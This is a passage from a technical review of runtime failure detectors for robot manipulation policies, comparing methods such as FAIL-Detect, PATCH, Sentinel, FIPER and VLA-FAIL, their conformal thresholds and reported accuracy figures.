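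Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, computes a single score from the two latest observations and, in some versions, the planned action chunk. It then compares the score with a threshold that changes during the rollout. They train the score on demonstrations and set the threshold using successful rollouts of the finished policy. They compared nine ways of computing the score, and logpZO and random network distillation did best overall.

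### From an observation to a score

The logpZO score, as described earlier, uses a flow model to turn an observation into noise. Let O be an observation from a demonstration, which in the nut task is a vector of 274 numbers for the image features and the robot's state. Let Z be random noise of the same length. Training mixes the two as

O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1,

and teaches a network f to output the direction Z − O. At run time, the monitor starts from a new observation and follows the network's directions to an estimate of the matching noise, Z_O. The score is the squared length ‖Z_O‖².

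The flow is meant to map familiar observations to standard normal noise. The squared length of a vector of 274 standard normal numbers averages 274 and exceeds 330 in only about 1 draw in 100. Training does not control where the flow maps an unfamiliar observation, so the result may lie much farther out, but it does not have to. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that flow models sometimes assign high likelihood to anomalous data because they tend to capture correlations between pixels rather than what an image shows.

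To save time, Xu and colleagues follow the flow in a single step:

Z_O = O + f(O, 0).

They expect this to give ordinary noise for familiar observations too, but at s = 0 the network's input is O alone. If training pairs each observation with independent noise, as is usual, that input contains no information about Z, so the best output is the average of Z − O, which is −O. A familiar observation should then score close to zero instead of 274. In effect, the shortcut makes the score measure how badly the network reproduces −O. If one of the 274 numbers is 0.8 and the network outputs −0.78, that number adds only 0.0004 to the score. If an unfamiliar scene changes it to 2.5 and the network outputs −1.9, it adds 0.36.

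Random network distillation (RND), the method behind the RND-OE detector described earlier, relies on the same effect more explicitly. It trains one network to copy the output of another, whose weights are random and never change. Because the fixed network computes an arbitrary function, the copy has no way to predict its output far from the training data. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs. FAIL-Detect gives both networks the planned action chunk as well as the observation, so the score can also rise when an unusual plan follows a familiar observation.

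### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Suppose an engineer has 20 successful rollouts and accepts false alarms in 10 percent of future successful ones. The engineer records the highest score in each rollout and sorts these 20 peaks from smallest to largest. With n rollouts and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here (20 + 1) × 0.9 is 18.9, so the threshold is the 19th smallest peak.

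Suppose a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the other 20, and the 21 rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Its peak is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5 percent. This holds however good or bad the score is.

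| Successful rollouts | Accepted false-alarm rate | Threshold | Chance that a new success exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | No peak is high enough | |
| 19 | 5% | Largest peak | 5.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 19th smallest peak | 9.5% |
| 99 | 1% | Largest peak | 1.0% |
| 629 | 5% | 599th smallest peak | 4.9% |

Setting the threshold at level α requires at least 1/α − 1 rollouts. With fewer, the formula calls for a peak beyond the largest one recorded. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 19 rollouts, the minimum for a 5 percent level, so its threshold was the largest peak.

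The guarantee holds only on average. With 19 rollouts, there is a 13.5 percent chance (0.9¹⁹) that all of their peaks fall below the level that 10 percent of successful rollouts exceed. About one engineer in seven would therefore get an actual false-alarm rate above 10 percent, more than twice the intended 5 percent. With 629 rollouts, the actual rate would usually lie between 3 and 7 percent.

Using one peak score per rollout matters because an alarm at any step interrupts the robot. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead sets its threshold from the scores of individual frames, with α = 0.001. In a successful rollout of 500 frames, this allows an average of 0.5 frames above the threshold. If frames exceeded the threshold independently, 39 percent of successful rollouts would raise an alarm. High scores tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but the formula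 no longer bounds the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm.

### A threshold that changes during the task

A constant threshold has to lie above the most unusual moments of an ordinary rollout, such as the moment when the gripper closes on the nut. At quieter moments, the score can then rise far above normal without an alarm. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a band that follows the normal course of the score:

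1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups.
2. Use the first group to compute the mean score μ_t at each step t and a scale s_t, which can be larger at steps where successful rollouts differ more.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ_t)/s_t at any step.
4. Take the (1 − α) quantile of these values as the width h, and set the threshold at μ_t + h·s_t.

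Each rollout in the second group again contributes a single number, so the same ranking argument, with the rounding described above, applies to the whole rollout.

With made-up numbers, suppose the mean score is 20 with a scale of 2 while the gripper approaches the nut, and 60 with a scale of 10 while it closes. If h is 1.5, the thresholds (the mean plus h times the scale) are 23 and 75. A score of 40 then raises an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. With a constant threshold of 75, it would raise no alarm in either phase.

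STAC, a score from Agia's monitor, measures how much successive action plans disagree. When Xu and colleagues replaced its constant threshold with a changing one, the average alarm on the nut task moved from step 352 to step 119. Successful rollouts took 151 steps on average.

A time-varying band requires the robot to be at roughly the same stage of the task at a given step in every rollout. If the robot moves more slowly in a new scene, the gripper may close after the band has narrowed again, causing a false alarm. Lee and Har use a constant threshold for this reason.

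### What the guarantee does not cover

Conformal prediction bounds the chance of an alarm during a successful rollout under the same conditions as the calibration rollouts, but it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. For example, a constant score would never exceed its threshold, so the monitor would satisfy the guarantee without detecting any failures. Agia notes that a guarantee on detection would require calibrating on failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

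The guarantee also does not limit the share of alarms that are false. On the can task, the flow-matching policy succeeded in 98 percent of 1,000 normal rollouts. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would mean 49 false alarms among the 980 successes. Even if the monitor detected all 20 failures, 71 percent of its alarms would be false.

When the scene changes, the calibration rollouts no longer represent new rollouts, and the monitor's false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that this happens frequently in robotics. Ward and colleagues add that the change can be gradual, as when hardware wears, a sensor drifts or an operator's habits shift. A monitor may therefore lose its guarantee in the unfamiliar situations it is meant to judge.

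Researchers do not always have enough data for the guarantee, even in familiar scenes. Xu and colleagues used a 5 percent level for all their real-robot tests, which requires at least 19 rollouts to set the width of the band. They used between 12 and 23, with fewer than 19 in five of the eight configurations. With 12 rollouts, even a threshold at the largest value would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 7.7 percent.

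Ward and colleagues had seven successful recordings for calibration and seven for testing. They aimed to raise no alarm in at least 85 percent of successful runs, but with four of their seven scores the average was only 65 to 81 percent. Rolland and colleagues averaged their calibrated results over values of α from 80 to 95 percent, and the guarantee allows alarms in up to a fraction α of successful runs.

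### How FAIL-Detect performed

The simulated tests used four robomimic tasks, Square, Can, Transport and Toolhang. In Transport, one robot arm passes a hammer to another, and in Toolhang, the robot assembles a frame from several parts. Xu and colleagues ran a flow-matching policy 1,000 times per task under normal conditions and 2,000 times with the camera bump described earlier. On hardware, they tested towel folding and spill cleaning with up to 50 rollouts per condition. In one condition, a person pulled the towel out of position after the first fold.

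Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on hardware when the best score was used for each test. These averages are optimistic because Xu and colleagues picked the best scores after seeing the results, while an engineer has to choose one beforehand. The logpZO score would have been a reasonable choice, since it ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation. RND ranked in the top three in 10.

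A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 76 percent can still miss many failures. If it raised an alarm on 5 percent of successful rollouts, as intended, it would have caught only 57 percent of failures. The hardware figures are also uncertain because there were so few failures. One test of towel folding in the usual scene had 18 successes and two failures, so a detector's true positive rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

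logpZO had a clearer advantage in speed. On the nut task, it took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it samples 256 action plans each time. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the hardware tests because it was too slow.

In simulation, thresholds from normal rollouts still worked fairly well after the camera bump. On hardware, they caused the false alarms described earlier for the crumpled and green towels, and some detectors flagged almost every success. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to FAIL-Detect comparing every observation with the same set of past successes. A harmless drift in the image features can then look like a failure, no matter how the threshold varies over time.

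To address this, Xu and colleagues recalibrated with successful rollouts from the changed scene. This improved the results, but it requires knowing about the change in advance. Needing new rollouts also weakens the argument that failure data is scarce. For the crumpled towel, calibration used 17 successes, and the policy succeeded about 60 percent of the time. At that rate, collecting 17 successes takes about 28 attempts, including about 11 failures that go unused if the monitor is trained only on successes.

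### What the scores respond to

Many of FAIL-Detect's alarms coincided with a visible event. The logpZO score jumped when the nut slipped, when the two arms dropped the hammer, and when an attempt to fold the towel failed. These alarms come too late to prevent the failure, but they can help engineers find the fault in a recording.

Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A closed gripper at the wrong time can indicate a failure, but a score based only on the gripper's state cannot show whether the robot is holding the right object.

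Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, attribute this to FAIL-Detect joining image features and robot state into one vector, where they think the two become entangled and one can outweigh the other. Their detector also learns only from successful demonstrations, but it tracks points on the objects and uses the robot's state as context for judging how those points move.

On simulated LIBERO tasks with three kinds of induced fault, FAIL-Detect reached an AUROC of 0.79 when the gripper stayed open instead of grasping, 0.67 when an object slipped and 0.66 when the arm headed for the wrong compartment. RC-NF scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on all three. FAIL-Detect did best on the fault that involved the gripper directly, which fits the observation by Xu and colleagues. The robot's state is still useful to RC-NF, whose average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.72 without it.

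Huang, Cai and colleagues compared logpZO and RND with their own monitor, which also learned only from successes, on tasks for a surgical robot, two of them simulated. Their monitor uses the last four images and the next four commanded actions to check whether the image that follows is a normal result. Like logpZO, it runs a flow back to noise and takes the squared length of the resulting noise vector. The table shows how many failures each score detected from the wrist camera in six of the simulated tests, and its detection rate across all 320 failures.

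| Failure | logpZO | RND | With image history and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blood covers the view of the needle | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar place | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gripper drops the needle | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle slips | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ring slips | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arm drifts sideways with the ring | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
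| All failures | 61.9% | 42.2% | 95.6% |

All three monitors had a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent. The logpZO score detected every failure in which blood or an unfamiliar starting position made the image unusual. It missed most failures in which each image looked normal but did not follow from the previous images and the robot's commands. The monitor with image history but no actions detected 83.4 percent of all failures, which means that much of the improvement came from using a sequence instead of a single moment.

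We can learn little from these results about harmless novelty, because the successful test runs had no deliberate changes. The new monitor's advantage also depended on the camera. With a fixed camera, it caught 46.2 percent of failures and logpZO caught 47.2 percent. With the wrist camera, the new monitor's alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

Ward and colleagues found a possible exception to late alarms. Their monitor, trained on recordings of a robot successfully handling cables in a data center, predicts the robot's next images and uses its own uncertainty as the score. In one failed run, the score rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, while the grippers still visibly held it. But the score had also risen during earlier attempts to grab a cable, which were uncommon in the training data but were not failures. Across the dataset, the monitor's accuracy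 was 92.0 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for logpZO. The test set had only seven successes and nine failures, so that difference is too small to rank the two monitors.

Rolland and colleagues found that some failures, such as putting a cup in the wrong place on a set table, change few pixels and leave the arm's motion looking normal. Their best score instead compares each object's path with the demonstrations and checks whether the objects move together in the usual way. On their own table-setting and waste-sorting tasks, the correlation between alarms and true failures was 0.64, compared with 0.33 for logpZO, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The method tracks only the center of each object, so it could miss a nut that sits on the peg at an angle.

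### PATCH and the robot's planned path

None of these changes lets a monitor determine whether an unfamiliar object is in the robot's way. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by looking for unexpected changes only where the robot is about to move. Like FAIL-Detect, it learns from normal rollouts, without labels for failures or human interventions.

A pretrained encoder divides the image from an overhead camera into 16 × 16 patches and describes each one by a vector. A second network predicts the current vectors from earlier images, the robot's state and its actions. For each patch, it outputs a mean and a variance, so PATCH can compute how unlikely the observed vector is. It then takes three further steps:

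- It discounts patches where the robot's own arm, gripper or held object explains the change.
- It projects the path of the planned action chunk into the image and keeps only the patches along that path.
- It accumulates the remaining evidence and raises an alarm only if the evidence persists for several frames.

If an obstacle appears, PATCH stores its prediction of the normal scene in the recent history instead of the observed patches, so that the network does not begin to predict the obstacle. A patch counts as unusual if its prediction error exceeds the 99.5th percentile of errors on the training data. This threshold does not guarantee a false-alarm rate because it is not a conformal threshold for whole rollouts.

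In the main test, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues compared PATCH with several other monitors on 400 short segments from two real tasks, folding a towel and placing a cup on a rack. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from the current observation to the nearest cluster of training observations. The FIPER-style monitor follows Römer and colleagues in combining the observation with the planned actions. The table gives the percentage of segments each monitor flagged. The monitors should have flagged only the segments in the last column.

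| Monitor | Usual scene | Clutter outside the path | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 1 | 78 | 90 | 99 |
| RND with actions | 2 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| FIPER-style | 3 | 26 | 39 | 86 |
| Patch changes in the whole image | 9 | 12 | 97 | 98 |
| PATCH | 5 | 4 | 7 | 97 |

PCA-kmeans caught nearly every lasting obstruction but also flagged most of the harmless clutter. Restricting the patch changes to the planned path reduced alarms for clutter from 12 to 4 percent but barely helped with brief obstructions, which still caused alarms in 91 percent of segments. Predicting how the patches should change reduced that figure to 31 percent. Discounting the robot's own motion and waiting for the evidence to persist brought it down to 7 percent.

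In a live test with 20 trials per monitor, PATCH correctly signaled 18 obstructions and the FIPER-style monitor signaled 16. The difference was larger after the path had been cleared, which PATCH detected in 18 trials and the FIPER-style monitor in seven. As a result, the robot completed its task 17 times with PATCH and six times with the FIPER-style monitor.

The labels in the main test record whether something blocked the planned path, not whether the rollout would have failed. A policy might steer around a lasting obstruction, and many failures involve no obstruction. If the nut slips inside the gripper, the change falls in the region that PATCH attributes to the robot's own motion, so PATCH would probably miss it. PATCH also needs a fixed, calibrated camera to project the path correctly. If someone bumps the camera, PATCH may check the wrong part of the image for obstacles.

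## Do the policy's planned actions help separate harmless novelty from coming failure?

The policy's planned actions often help. When a policy can handle an unfamiliar scene, the action chunks it plans tend to agree, and when it is heading for failure they often conflict. A monitor that checks the plans can therefore ignore many harmless changes that would set off a novelty alarm. It still misses failures in which the policy keeps planning the same wrong movement. The evidence for combining plan checks with novelty detection depends heavily on a few dozen real rollouts.

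### Comparing successive plans

The STAC score, which measures how much successive plans disagree, is half of a monitor called Sentinel. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which later became part of Agia's dissertation.

Sentinel divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy's plans keep changing, as when an arm jitters between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a task progression failure, the plans are consistent but do not accomplish the task, as when the robot stalls or puts an object in the wrong place.

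STAC looks for erratic behavior. Suppose the policy plans 16 actions, executes eight and plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one then cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be a poor test, because a generative policy may sample the left route once and the right route the next time. STAC therefore samples a whole batch of plans at each planning step and compares the two batches. One of the distances it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

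MMD² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

The similarity of two plans is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. If every old and new plan goes left, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If every old plan goes left and every new plan goes right, the result is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

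STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a constant conformal threshold.

A policy that steadily carries the nut to the wrong place would have a low STAC score, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, either GPT-4o or Claude depending on the task. The model receives a task description, the camera images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot usually needs less urgent attention than one that is moving erratically. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model detects a failure.

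One test was the box-closing task described earlier, a simulation with two mobile robot arms. The table shows the results for boxes of unfamiliar sizes, where the policy's failures were mostly erratic.

| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Detection time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty in the policy's embedding | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.6 |
| Novelty in the embedding of CLIP, a general image encoder | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.2 |
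| STAC | 0.99 | 0.93 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o with video | 0.69 | 0.95 | 21.0 |
| Sentinel | 1.00 | 0.90 | 14.3 |

Unlike the novelty scores, STAC raised no alarm on most successful runs, and it still caught almost every failure, but its alarms came much later than theirs. Adding GPT-4o to STAC, as Sentinel does, slightly lowered accuracy on this task, from 0.96 to 0.91 across familiar and unfamiliar boxes. GPT-4o added false alarms, and STAC had missed very few failures for it to catch.

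GPT-4o needed the video. When it received only the latest image, it flagged every rollout as a failure.

Sentinel's second half was more useful when failures were steady. In tests that mainly caused task progression failures, STAC alone detected 44 percent of them and Sentinel detected 93 percent. Agia and colleagues also tested ten successful and ten failed rollouts on a real robot that had to push a chair under a table. STAC caught eight failures with one false alarm, and GPT-4o caught nine with none. Together they caught all ten with one false alarm.

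### Measuring how scattered the plans are

FIPER, the failure predictor from Römer and colleagues, combines the plans with a novelty score. Each time the policy plans, FIPER does the following:

1. It computes the RND-OE novelty score, which applies random network distillation to the policy's observation embedding.
2. It samples a batch of action chunks for the current observation and computes their action-chunk entropy, or ACE.
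3. It adds up the most recent values of each score over a sliding window.
4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time.

To compute ACE, FIPER converts each plan into a sequence of gripper positions. For each future step, it divides the space these positions cover into small cells and counts how many of the sampled plans fall into each. If p_c is the share of plans in cell c, the entropy for that step is

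E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

and ACE is the sum of E over all steps in the chunk.

FIPER uses entropy because variance doesn't distinguish between having several good options and having no clear plan. Suppose it samples 32 plans for passing an obstacle, using cells 1 cm wide. If 16 plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left and 16 put it 10 cm to the right, the variance is 100 cm², but the plans occupy only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight neighboring cells, the variance is only about 5 cm², but the entropy is 3 bits. The second policy has the lower variance even though it lacks a precise target, which matters more when the gripper has to close on a small nut, while the first has two clear options.

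ACE and STAC also respond to different events. In the made-up cases below, two plans have a similarity of 1 if they follow the same route and 0 otherwise, and each route occupies one cell.

| Old plans | New plans | STAC distance (MMD²) | Entropy of the new plans (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left | All left | 0 | 0 |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 | 1 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 | 0 |
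| All left | All right | 2 | 0 |
| Spread over eight routes | Spread over the same eight routes | 0 | 3 |

In the third row, the STAC distance rises even though the policy has only committed to one of two good routes. Römer and colleagues criticize STAC for this. ACE has the opposite weakness in the fourth row, where its entropy stays at zero even though the policy abruptly switches plans. Only ACE responds to the scatter in the last row, where the plans are badly but consistently scattered.

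The sliding window helps keep brief disturbances from triggering false alarms. A policy can often recover from one strange observation, and varied demonstrations can make its planned actions briefly more spread out even in a successful rollout. With a one-step window, both FIPER and logpZO, the flow-based novelty score described earlier, flagged most successful rollouts. Longer windows reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

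### Five tasks and four groups of rollouts

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, taking the rollouts for PushT and PushChair from Agia and colleagues. They trained the novelty score and set the thresholds with 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and ten per real task.

| Task | Familiar test rollouts (success rate) | Changed test rollouts (success rate) | What changed |
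|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks into boxes, simulated | 100 (89%) | 300 (57%) | Block sizes and box positions |
| Stacking blocks, simulated | 200 (60%) | 600 (36%) | Block sizes and target position |
| PushT, pushing a T-shaped block, simulated | 150 (40%) | 150 (29%) | Shape and size of the block |
| Pretzel, folding a rope, real | None | 20 (50%) | Position and rotation of the rope |
| PushChair, pushing a chair, real | None | 20 (67%) | Starting pose of the chair |

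Both ACE and the novelty score were higher on average for failures in familiar scenes than for successes in changed ones, as the hardest part of the four-case test described earlier requires. The novelty score separated these two groups better than PCA-kmeans and logpZO did, and ACE separated them better than STAC did. The evidence on failures in familiar scenes comes only from simulation, because the real tasks had no test rollouts in such scenes.

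A difference in average scores does not guarantee good alarms. PCA-kmeans, the cluster-based novelty score, gave clearly higher scores to failures than to successes. But with a threshold applied, it flagged about three-quarters of the successes (a TNR of 0.24, compared with 0.65 for FIPER).

The next table gives balanced accuracy. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten threshold settings, with intended false-alarm rates from 1 to 10 percent.

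| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | STAC | FIPER's novelty half | FIPER's action half | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| PushChair | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

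FIPER has the best average, but the ranking varies by task. PCA-kmeans is the best monitor on the stacking task but no better than chance on the chair task. logpZO is slightly ahead of FIPER on sorting and far behind it on PushT and Pretzel.

Adding novelty to the action half made almost no difference in simulation, where the two columns never differ by more than 0.01. The rise in the average from 0.74 to 0.78 comes from the real tasks, and four-fifths of it comes from PushChair. On that task, FIPER's TNR was 0.93 and the action half's was 0.60, but with only 20 test rollouts, that means about four fewer false alarms. The evidence for checking the plans is therefore stronger than the evidence for also requiring novelty.

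The Pretzel task shows why a monitor must keep checking after the first image. Rotating the rope around its own axis changes how it bends, but this isn't visible on camera until the robot has put one end down and the rope springs back. FIPER caught all ten failures on this task, including two caused by such rotations, but also flagged about three of the ten successes. On average, its alarms came a third of the way through the failed rollouts. FIPER's action signal alone also caught every failure and raised its alarms after 13 percent of the maximum length, so waiting for both signals delayed the alarm.

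### Both signals or either

The reason for requiring both signals is that each has its own false alarms. A new tablecloth raises the novelty score but may leave the plans in agreement. A moment with many acceptable ways to move can scatter the plans in a perfectly familiar scene. The cost is that FIPER stays silent if either signal misses the failure. The nut task gives five cases:

| What happens | Observation unfamiliar? | Plans scattered? | Require both | Accept either |
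|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tablecloth, and the nut goes on the peg | Yes | No | Silent: right | Alarm: wrong |
| A knocked camera, and the gripper dithers beside the nut | Yes | Yes | Alarm: right | Alarm: right |
| A knocked camera, and the gripper closes firmly on air | Yes | No | Silent: wrong | Alarm: right |
| The usual scene, but the gripper dithers and drops the nut | No | Yes | Silent: wrong | Alarm: right |
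| The usual scene, but a firm, off-center grasp lets the nut slip | No | No | Silent: wrong | Silent: wrong |

Römer and colleagues compared the two rules using three types of threshold. The conformal band and the constant conformal threshold are both based on the whole rollout. The per-step threshold is based on each planning step separately and is the lowest of the three.

| Rule | Threshold | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
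|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require both | Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Require both | Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Require both | Per step | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Accept either | Conformal band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Accept either | Constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Accept either | Per step | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

With per-step thresholds, accepting either signal as a warning caught every failure but also flagged 95 percent of successes, which makes it almost useless. Requiring both signals caught 91 percent of failures and flagged 35 percent of successes. This comparison somewhat favors the stricter rule, because a rule that accepts either signal needs higher thresholds. With a constant threshold, the either-signal rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68, and Römer and colleagues suggest that version where a missed failure could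 hurt someone.

These figures also explain why the novelty half added so little in simulation. With per-step thresholds, at least one signal fired in 95 percent of successful rollouts, and both fired together in 35 percent. The action half on its own, with nearly the same window, fired in about 44 percent, so the novelty half must have fired in at least 95 + 35 − 44 = 86 percent. It exceeded its threshold in most rollouts regardless of outcome, so whether FIPER raised an alarm usually depended on the plans.

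### How well FIPER's claims hold up

FIPER is proven to rarely raise an alarm during a successful rollout under familiar conditions, because it can raise one only when its action half does, and a conformal threshold limits how often that happens. But the proof covers only the conformal band and the constant threshold. FIPER's main accuracy result, 0.78 with early alarms, comes from the per-step threshold, which gives a rollout a new chance of a false alarm at every planning step. The intended false-alarm rates averaged 5.5 percent, but the actual rate was 35 percent.

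Part of the excess comes from changed scenes, to which no guarantee applies. But the two conformal thresholds were tested on the same scenes and flagged only 13 to 16 percent of successes. Their alarms also came later, nearly halfway through the failed rollouts, and Römer and colleagues consider these thresholds better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

Two shortcuts weaken the guarantee even for the conformal thresholds. FIPER trains its novelty network on the same rollouts that set the threshold, so new successes will tend to look less familiar than those used for training, and the threshold will be too low. The real tasks also had only ten successful rollouts for calibration, which is enough for an intended false-alarm rate of 10 percent but not for any of the nine lower rates in the average.

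Another reason for caution is that Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type to maximize timestep-wise accuracy across the same five tasks on which they reported results. An engineer with a new task could not do this. All the methods had this advantage, but FIPER has two windows to adjust and the others have one, so there were more ways to fit it to those tasks.

The chosen windows were 25 and 50 planning steps long. The longest PushT rollout had 38 steps and the longest PushChair rollout had 22, so the 50-step window never filled up on these tasks. It added up the score from the start of the rollout, which Römer and colleagues criticize STAC for doing. The per-step threshold reduces the problem by comparing each total with the totals of successful rollouts at the same step.

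The baselines' scores also depend on their settings. Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 0.90 for STAC on PushT, but STAC scored 0.71 in the FIPER tests on the same recorded rollouts. The FIPER tests replaced STAC's running total with a 15-step window, because that gave the best timestep-wise accuracy across all five tasks, and averaged the results over several thresholds. With these settings, STAC raised false alarms in 7 percent of successful rollouts but missed half of the failures.

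On PushT, FIPER caught nearly all the failures that began in familiar scenes, even though it would also be expected to miss them. About 90 of the roughly 196 failures happened with the familiar block. FIPER's TPR was 0.98, so it missed about four failures in total and must have caught at least 85 of those 90. Perhaps the policy's mistakes led to unfamiliar observations, or perhaps the novelty threshold was so low that ordinary scenes exceeded it. The second explanation is plausible because FIPER also flagged 56 percent of the successes.

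Römer and colleagues acknowledge that an accuracy of 0.78 may be too low for an assembly line, where failures have to be caught reliably and each false alarm is expensive.

### Plan agreement in larger policies

ACE and STAC need many sampled plans at every planning step, which is slow for a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that needs only the plan the robot will use. This monitor also combines a novelty score with a check of the plans, but it raises an alarm if either score is too high.

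The novelty score is a Mahalanobis distance, computed from the features just before the VLA's last layer. These features normally depend on the random noise from which the VLA starts as well as on the observation. VLA-FAIL therefore computes them with the same noise every time, so that the score changes only when the observation does. For each position s in the action chunk, it calculates

d_s = (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s),

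where f_s is the current feature vector and μ_s and Σ_s are the mean and covariance of the corresponding features in the training data. The score is the largest d_s. Fixing the noise matters a great deal. When Seligmann and colleagues gave random network distillation features with varying noise instead, its average score on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The other score, action chunk consistency, is the distance between the overlapping parts of the old and new plans, divided by how far the gripper is about to move. A 2 mm difference in gripper position gives a score of 0.02 during a 100 mm movement, but 0.4 during a 5 mm adjustment above the peg. Even a good policy sometimes changes its plan, so each new value contributes only a tenth to a running average, and only lasting disagreement raises an alarm.

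This added 3 milliseconds to the 136 that the VLA X-VLA took to produce each plan, and 1 millisecond to the 77 that π0.5 took. ACE and STAC were too slow to run live with 32 sampled plans, so Seligmann and colleagues tested them on recordings.

They ran both VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts each, and in the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged rollouts that failed and recall is the TPR. A perfect monitor has a score of 1, and a useless one has a score close to the failure rate. Failure rates differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The real-task scores are averages over the six tasks.

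| Score | Real tasks, X-VLA | Real tasks, π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Feature distance (novelty) | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Plan consistency | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| VLA-FAIL (either of the last two) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

On average, plan consistency matched or beat both the feature distance and the combination of the two in all four settings, so adding novelty did not improve accuracy overall. It can, however, allow earlier alarms. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, Seligmann and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance between early alarms and precision, but with π0.5 it was no better than plan consistency alone.

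The combination was useful on individual tasks. Plan consistency worked well when the robot moved in rapid jerks, while the feature distance tended to catch more failures when the robot repeated the same failed attempt or fell back on a default movement that did not fit the scene.

A single test is not enough to choose a monitor. On LIBERO-Plus, STAC was almost perfect with X-VLA but had the worst score in the table with π0.5.

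Action-based scores can also perform worse than simple novelty scores. Park and colleagues tested several monitors on OpenVLA with familiar LIBERO tasks. ACE had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 and STAC 0.67, while a novelty score based on distance to the nearest familiar embeddings reached 0.76. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there were no overlapping plans for the action-based scores to compare. This may also help explain why Mahato and Ren's action-variation baseline did no better than chance on the same policy.

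When a policy stops confidently or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction, its features and plans can both look normal. Seligmann and colleagues expect VLA-FAIL to miss such failures. Like Agia and colleagues, they recommend adding a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is doing the task. ActProbe takes the instruction into account and learns from rollouts with known outcomes. According to Zhu and colleagues, it also uses the size and consistency of actions.

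## How much do recorded failures improve prediction?

Recorded failures usually improve prediction, but the benefit varies widely. In eight of ten tests on tasks absent from training, detectors trained on failed rollouts beat the best action-based monitor that did not use them, by 0.01 to 0.16 on scales where 1 is perfect. The evidence is weaker for warnings before a failure, and none of the main studies tested a kind of failure missing from the training data.

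### What labeled failures change

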